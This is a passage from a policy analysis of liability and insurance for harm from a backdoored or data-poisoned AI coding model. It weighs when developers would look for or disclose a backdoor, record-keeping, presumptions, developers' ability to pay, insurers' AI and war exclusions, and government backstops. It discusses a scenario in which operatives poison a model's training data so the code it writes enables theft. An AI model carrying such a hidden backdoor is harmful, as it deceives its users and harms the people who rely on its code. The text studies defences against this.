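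The European Union's new product liability directive gives victims three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Their right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Ten years is long enough for a coding model that its developer replaces after a year, but might be too short for the software that the model wrote.

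### Whether a liable developer would look less hard

Ramakrishnan's objection that liability discourages investigation applies mainly after release. Before release, a backdoor has harmed no customers, so a developer that finds one owes them nothing and avoids future damages.

Suppose a released model does $1 billion of harm a month for nine months unless someone stops it. If the developer doesn't search for a backdoor, victims have the 8% chance of a successful claim calculated above, and the developer expects to pay $720 million in damages. If it finds and announces the backdoor, the harm stops, but victims' chance of a successful claim rises to 16% because they no longer have to discover the backdoor themselves. A developer that does this after three months expects to pay $480 million, so it should search. After six months, it would expect to pay $960 million, so a developer that cared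 only about damages would not search.

A developer has even less incentive to look for a compromise if announcing one gives victims all the proof they need. If every claim then succeeded, searching would save the developer money only in the first three weeks. Better records and easier rules of proof can therefore discourage a developer from looking, unless the law also makes silence more expensive.

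Nobody has measured whether AI developers behave this way. Anthropic published the failure of its own filter and log, which suggests that concern about lawsuits doesn't always prevent disclosure. But discovering a backdoor in a flagship model would be far more expensive than discovering that failure.

### Records and incident reports

A law could require developers to keep the records that victims need. The most important record in court is a copy of the model that customers used. Saving every version produced during training would be impractical, because a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, and saving it at each of 100,000 training steps would fill 200,000 terabytes. Saving every thousandth step would take only 200 terabytes and would still help investigators narrow down when the behaviour appeared.

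Developers have to keep records long enough to trace tampering that is discovered late. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the automatic logs of high-risk systems, but the developer in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario discovers the tampering after nine months. Developers could also deposit a daily fingerprint of their logs with an outside body, which would expose later edits without revealing trade secrets.

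Collecting incident reports from many customers makes a compromised model easier to discover, because a single customer has too little data. If a bank expects to find 100 flaws in the code a model writes, finding 110 would not seem unusual, since the number varies by about 10 through chance alone. Across 1,000 similar banks, the expected total is 100,000 and the chance variation is only about 300, so an office that received all their reports could tell from a total of 110,000 that something was wrong. It still couldn't tell whether someone had tampered with the model or the new version simply wrote worse code.

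The Justice Department's experience with Orion shows that whoever receives a report must also be able to interpret it. Several skilled organisations examined the warning sign and missed its meaning. GAO adds that federal agencies shared information slowly and with difficulty during the response.

### Presumptions in the victim's favour

The EU directive already presumes a defect in some cases, and American judges have occasionally done something similar for causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a hospital gave a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug. A federal appeals court let the trial judge infer that the overdose caused her fatal illness, because doses are limited to reduce the risk of such harm.

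A law could similarly presume that tampering caused any theft committed through code that a compromised model wrote. In the bank example, the developer would then pay for seven thefts when tampering had caused five, or 40% too much. That is a smaller error than paying for none, but it would raise the price of every coding model. A narrower rule would apply the presumption only if the developer had failed to keep the required records. Developers with good records could then defend themselves, and others would have a reason to improve theirs.

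### Protection for prompt disclosure

Developers would disclose more if doing so harmed them less. Under American law since 2004, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess and help the victims has had to pay them only their actual losses instead of triple damages. American aviation regulators waive penalties for many accidental violations if the pilot reports them within ten days.

The cartel rule suits tampering better, because the victims still receive compensation. In the nine-month example, doubling the damages for concealed harm would raise the expected cost of staying silent from $720 million to $1.44 billion. Announcing the backdoor would then be cheaper at any time before the ninth month. Doubling is enough only because victims would discover half of all backdoors themselves, and the multiple would have to be larger if they discovered fewer.

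The protection should require the developer to hand over its evidence when it makes the announcement. Otherwise, a developer could announce "an integrity issue", receive the discount and leave its customers without the evidence to prove a claim.

### Penalties that need no proof of harm

A regulator that fines developers for missing safeguards doesn't need to find a backdoor, a victim or an attacker. Britain's data protection regulator fined British Airways £20 million in 2020 for poor security that had exposed the data of more than 400,000 customers, and didn't have to show that any of them had lost money. That fine followed an attack, but a regulator could act after an inspection alone.

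If a safeguard costs $10 million a year and inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing its absence, a developer that cares only about money won't buy it unless the fine for omitting it exceeds $20 million. California's current maximum of $1 million per violation would be too low even if inspectors were certain to notice.

Such penalties work only for safeguards that an inspector can verify, so they would do little to encourage better searches for secret loyalties. They also would not compensate the bank or the shops, which would still have to prove every step of their claims.

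## Could developers and insurers pay for the damage?

Even victims who prove every step of a claim can collect only what the developer and its insurers are able to pay. Beyond that point the developer is judgment-proof, so the prospect of larger damages doesn't make it more careful.

### Trout's $20 billion test

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout asked whether each leading developer could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, which he chose as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, provide a few billion dollars of cover, and a company that combined several might reach $20 billion. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, but that money also backs all their other policies, which Trout estimates provide $30 trillion to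 $45 trillion of cover.

| Developer | Finances in Trout's 2025 analysis | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions each | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI | Revenue of $3.7 billion and a loss of about $5 billion in 2024 | Only if investors put in more money |
| Anthropic | Annualized revenue of about $2 billion | Probably not, unless it raised more |
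| xAI | Annualized revenue of $100 million, and a supercomputer | More likely than the other start-ups |
| Mistral, Cohere | Annualized revenue of $30 million to $100 million | Probably not |

Trout thought xAI was better able to pay for damage partly because Elon Musk, the world's richest person, backed it. His wealth is a weak guarantee, since shareholders don't normally have to pay their company's debts.

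Trout was surprised that the analysis suggested developers' limited ability to pay damages wasn't the industry's main problem. Trout doubted that Musk or OpenAI's Sam Altman would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and considered the race for market share more important.

### The same test with 2026 finances

Anthropic's financial position has changed most. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131 billion on hand before it listed its shares. A $20 billion judgment would have taken about 15% of that. The public offering then raised about $81 billion, although according to the prospectus, existing shareholders would sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds.

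In the Gordon–Loeb example, the developer owes other people $9 billion, or $45 billion if a court multiplies the damages by five to make up for harm that goes untraced. Anthropic could pay either sum in cash.

OpenAI would find it harder to pay. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026), but its operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year and another $40 billion next year. At this year's rate, a $20 billion judgment would equal more than five months of cash burn. OpenAI is a private company and doesn't publish full accounts, so outsiders can't tell how long its money would last.

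SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, has substantial income. Anthropic alone pays it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. But a parent company doesn't normally owe its subsidiary's debts, so victims of a compromised Grok might be able to collect only from xAI's own assets.

The large technology companies could still easily pay $20 billion. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, so $20 billion is less than two months' profit. For Meta, which made about $60 billion, it is four months' profit.

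An American judgment would have much less effect on a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek. Most of its assets are in China, where courts rarely enforce American judgments.

Some losses would be more than even the richest AI start-up could pay. In 2015 Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge estimated that a cyberattack that blacked out the north-eastern United States would cost the economy between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. If someone used a compromised model to cause such a blackout, Anthropic's $131 billion would cover little more than half of the lower figure.

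### Market value and reachable assets

Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, but a court couldn't use that sum to pay victims. The valuation reflects the profits investors expect, and the shares belong to the shareholders. A company can sell new shares to raise cash, but their price would fall after a disaster, when the company would need the money.

A developer can struggle to raise cash even without a disaster. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI set out in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. It cut the target to $20 billion and was still struggling to raise that in December.

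Reported losses can also be a misleading guide to what a developer could pay. Anthropic's accounts show a net loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing notes as the company's shares rose in value, and that its cash flow was positive, at $3.9 billion.

A court can seize a developer's cash, investments and equipment to pay victims, but developers rent much of their equipment. Cape Fear Advisors describes a separate company, which owes about $35 billion, that bought chips from Google and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its victims would have no claim to those chips. A developer's model weights would also be worth much less once someone had found a backdoor in them. Its engineers could leave, since California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

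In an American bankruptcy, victims usually share what is left with suppliers and other creditors who hold no collateral. Anthropic has committed to buying about $800 billion of computing, according to Mowshowitz, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion through 2030. Suppose a bankrupt developer has $130 billion in cash, owes its victims $100 billion, and faces claims of $300 billion from suppliers whose contracts it has broken. Each creditor would receive 32.5 cents on the dollar, so the victims would get $32.5 billion, even though the developer had enough cash to pay them in full. Suppliers would claim less if the developer could cancel its contracts cheaply, as with the SpaceX contract, which either side can end with 90 days' notice.

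A developer's market value affects how careful it is. The owners of a company worth $1.5 trillion would lose far more from bankruptcy than from a $20 billion judgment, and the simplest models of judgment-proofness leave this out. But once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, the threat of bankruptcy gives the owners no extra reason to keep the disaster from growing.

### The insurance that developers hold

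Frontier developers' known cover is small compared with what they might owe. OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report cited in Carrier Management (2025), though one person told the newspaper that the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would be only 1.5% of the liability in Trout's test.

A large claim can exceed a developer's insurance, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement shows. Semafor reported that the company would pay part of it from its own funds, and Sellers confirms that insurance didn't cover the full amount.

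Anthropic warns in its October 2026 prospectus that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It adds that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (reported in EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

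The warning alone is modest evidence, because companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding one. But Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at OpenAI's insurance broker, Aon, agrees with it. He said in 2025 that insurers lacked enough capacity to cover companies that provide models. Asianet Newsable quotes him as saying that insurers can't afford a mistake that becomes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

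### One model, thousands of claims

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year. It expects about 100 claims, costing $100 million, and will very rarely have more than 130, so it needs about $30 million in reserve for bad years. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the reserve costs $1.5 million a year. Each customer then pays about $10,150.

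Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same model, which has a 1% chance of being compromised each year. If it were compromised, every company would make a claim. The insurer would still pay an average of $100 million a year, but it would pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. Holding that much in reserve costs $500 million a year, so each customer would have to pay about $60,000 a year to insure against an average loss of $10,000, and many would go without insurance.

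Real losses would be less extreme, since companies use several models and a backdoor may not harm everyone who has it. But ordinary mistakes can cause the same problem. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI inspection system that passes a whole production run of faulty goods, turning one bad item into thousands of identical claims.

The developer's own insurer can limit its exposure more easily, because a liability policy often treats all the lawsuits over one error as a single claim. If 50 customers sue over the same breach and the policy's limit is $5 million per claim, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total. Claims accumulate mainly at the customers' insurers, because each customer has a separate policy with its own limit.

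### Scarce reinsurance

Insurers protect themselves by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurance companies. A reinsurer can cover hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan because the two are unlikely to strike in the same year. It can't spread the risk of a compromised model this way, because people in both places may be using the same model.

Cyber insurers pass roughly half of their premiums to reinsurers, so they have to offer less cover if reinsurers withdraw. During the ransomware losses of 2021, many insurers halved the most they would pay a single customer, for instance from $10 million to $5 million, partly because reinsurance had tightened.

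Other investors have supplied little of the missing capacity. Catastrophe bonds pay high interest, but investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. In late 2023, four insurers raised about $415 million with the first cyber catastrophe bonds sold to a broad range of investors. More than $40 billion of catastrophe bonds were outstanding at the time, mostly for natural disasters.

Cyber insurance prices have since fallen for two years, so reinsurers are evidently willing to cover ordinary attacks, but cover for very large losses is in short supply. S&P Global expects insurers to struggle to insure new data centres fully, because a single site can be worth $20 billion to $30 billion. Insurers have centuries of experience in pricing fires and storms, so if they struggle to cover that much against those risks, they are unlikely to offer more against a compromised model.

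### Exclusions for AI

Most older insurance policies didn't mention AI, so if an AI system caused a kind of loss that the policy covered, the insurer usually had to pay. Lawyers call this unstated coverage "silent AI". Insurers began to change this in 2025, when W. R. Berkley drafted a clause that excludes almost any use of AI from policies that cover directors and professional mistakes.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them.

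| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage from a company's products or finished work |

Jergler quotes a lawyer who had seen more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use the forms. Insurers that get permission may not add an exclusion to every policy. But the first form defines generative AI broadly enough to include a model that writes code, and it applies to harm "arising out of" AI, a phrase that could cover a long chain of events.

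These forms change general liability policies, which mainly cover physical harm, so they would make little difference to the bank in the earlier examples. They matter more to a hospital where a tampered model has caused a patient to receive the wrong dose. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* explains that cyber policies typically don't cover bodily injury. If the hospital's general liability policy excluded AI, neither policy would pay for the patient's injury. Other cover, such as medical malpractice insurance, might pay if it didn't exclude AI too.

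Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries that companies will use AI less if they can't insure it. The exclusions apply to every model, so a customer can't get cover by choosing a better-protected one. Customers therefore have less reason to insist on better protection, which could have pushed developers to protect the integrity of their models.

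### Merck and the war exclusion

Property policies have long excluded war, because it can destroy many insured buildings at once. Insurers tried to apply such an exclusion to a 2017 cyberattack, in which Russian military intelligence hid malicious code called NotPetya in updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. The code spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by the White House's estimate.

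The American drug company Merck put its loss at more than $1.4 billion. It had $1.75 billion of property cover against almost all risks, but its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government. A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in 2021. An appeals court agreed in 2023, holding that the exclusion required some military action and didn't apply to an attack on a company that supplied accounting software to civilian customers. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was to hear the case.

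Merck won largely because the exclusion was old and written with armed conflict in mind, and insurers have since written new ones. Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required its members' cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or its ability to function, though members can choose broader exclusions. The policies must also explain how the insurer and customer will decide whether a state was responsible.

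### Why cover might exclude a state-backed backdoor

In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, Chinese intelligence operatives poison a coding model. To refuse the resulting claims, an insurer would have to show that the operation met the policy's definition of a cyberattack, that a state was behind it and that it did enough damage for the policy to exclude it.

The insurer and the developer could argue over the definition if the operatives had only published poisoned text on public websites and waited for the developer to collect it. Proving that a state was responsible would also be difficult, although many policies let the insurer rely heavily on a government's public accusation. The required level of damage means that a policy might cover a backdoor that let spies into one bank but not one that disrupted the whole banking system.

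Many policies also exclude failures of critical infrastructure, whoever causes them. A customer could therefore have no cover for a blackout, even if the saboteur was a disgruntled engineer.

An exclusion leaves the developer to pay the damages itself, so it doesn't necessarily make the developer less careful. Suppose states account for half of the expected harm in the Gordon–Loeb example, and accurately priced insurance covers the other half. The developer still spends $90 million on integrity if it can pay the excluded damages in full, but $73.7 million if it can pay only $3 billion.

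The exclusion for attacks by foreign states discourages the developer from finding out who attacked it, because it could lose its insurance cover if its investigators proved that a foreign intelligence service was responsible. That finding would also help the government respond to the attack, so a law might have to require the investigation.

### Four ways to provide more cover

Developers and policymakers have considered several ways to fill the gap. The table applies them to the Gordon–Loeb example, assuming that the developer is fully liable for the $9 billion of harm to others unless the law caps its liability.

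| Arrangement | Integrity spending | Who bears the $9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Captive, with a developer that could pay anyway | $90 million | The developer |
| Mutual of five developers, equal shares | $42.9 million | The five developers |
| Mutual with accurate risk-based premiums | $90 million | The five developers |
| Free government cover above $3 billion | $53.2 million | The developer pays $3 billion, taxpayers $6 billion |
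| Government cover above $3 billion, accurately priced | $90 million | The developer pays $3 billion, the government $6 billion |
| Liability capped at $3 billion | $53.2 million | The developer pays $3 billion, victims lose $6 billion |

A captive is the easiest to set up. Carrier Management reports that OpenAI has discussed using its investors' money to create one. The developer would still be paying for its own accidents, so a captive doesn't change its incentive to be careful if it could have paid the damages anyway. Victims benefit mainly because money in the captive is harder for the developer to spend and for its other creditors to claim. But a captive holding $1 billion would add very little protection for people who had lost $20 billion.

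A mutual could raise more, but it would share losses among competitors. If each of five members paid a fifth of every claim, the developer responsible for a $9 billion loss would pay only $1.8 billion. That developer would spend less than half the best amount on integrity unless the mutual charged careless members more. The mutual would also be vulnerable to a single attack that worked against several members, for example because they had all collected the same poisoned text.

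### A government backstop

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, American insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies. Congress responded in 2002 with a programme in which the government shares the losses. Once total insured losses from an attack exceed $200 million, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible. The programme's limit is $100 billion a year. The government charges nothing in advance, though it must recover some of the money from policyholders afterwards.

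The programme can cover cyberattacks, but the Treasury first has to certify that the attackers meant to coerce the public or influence the government. A spy who plants a backdoor usually hopes nobody will notice it, so victims of a compromised model probably couldn't rely on the programme. The programme also shares only losses that an insurance policy covers.

Congress could create a similar programme for AI, but developers might get the cover without paying for the risk. If the government paid for all damage above $3 billion, a developer able to pay $9 billion would behave as if it could pay only $3 billion. This would probably increase the number of victims, although they would receive full compensation.

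Trout proposes that the government charge each developer a premium that reflects its risk. If a developer had a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, a fair premium would be $500 million a year, and halving the chance would save it $250 million a year. Trout points out that for the worst disasters such a premium is a tax on risk, since nobody could pay the claims. The government could spend the money on safety research. But it would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and developers would lobby for a low estimate.

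A smaller step would be to gather better estimates of potential losses. The terrorism programme asks insurers what they would lose in hypothetical disasters, such as an attack that disables several cloud-computing platforms. An essay published by AI Frontiers proposes a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risks. If one scenario involved a backdoor in a popular coding model, insurers would have to work out how many of their customers used it. The exercise would reveal correlated losses without committing the government to pay for them.

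### The nuclear liability scheme

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines compulsory insurance, a pool and a cap on liability. Each nuclear site must have $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of every American reactor contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, whoever caused the accident. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and the pool together come to roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

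American operators have never had to use the second layer. The accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million. A severe accident could easily exceed the cap. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion.

The effect of a similar scheme on AI developers would depend on what it replaced. A cap would weaken their incentive to be careful if they were already fully liable, but American law currently leaves most financial losses with the victims. Compared with no liability, strict liability capped at $3 billion would more than double the invented developer's integrity spending, from $21.6 million to $53.2 million. Trout has argued for this kind of bargain, in which developers accept strict but limited liability for certain catastrophes and nobody else can be sued over them.

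Five developers would have to promise about $3.2 billion each to match the nuclear pool's $16 billion. Anthropic could set that aside fairly easily, while a start-up that trained one frontier model might have to leave the market or find a richer partner.

An AI scheme would also need different rules about foreign attackers. The Price-Anderson Act excludes claims arising from an act of war, which was a reasonable way to keep bombed reactors out of a civilian compensation scheme. If Congress copied that exclusion into an AI law, developers and victims could spend years arguing over whether a foreign intelligence service's backdoor was an act of war.
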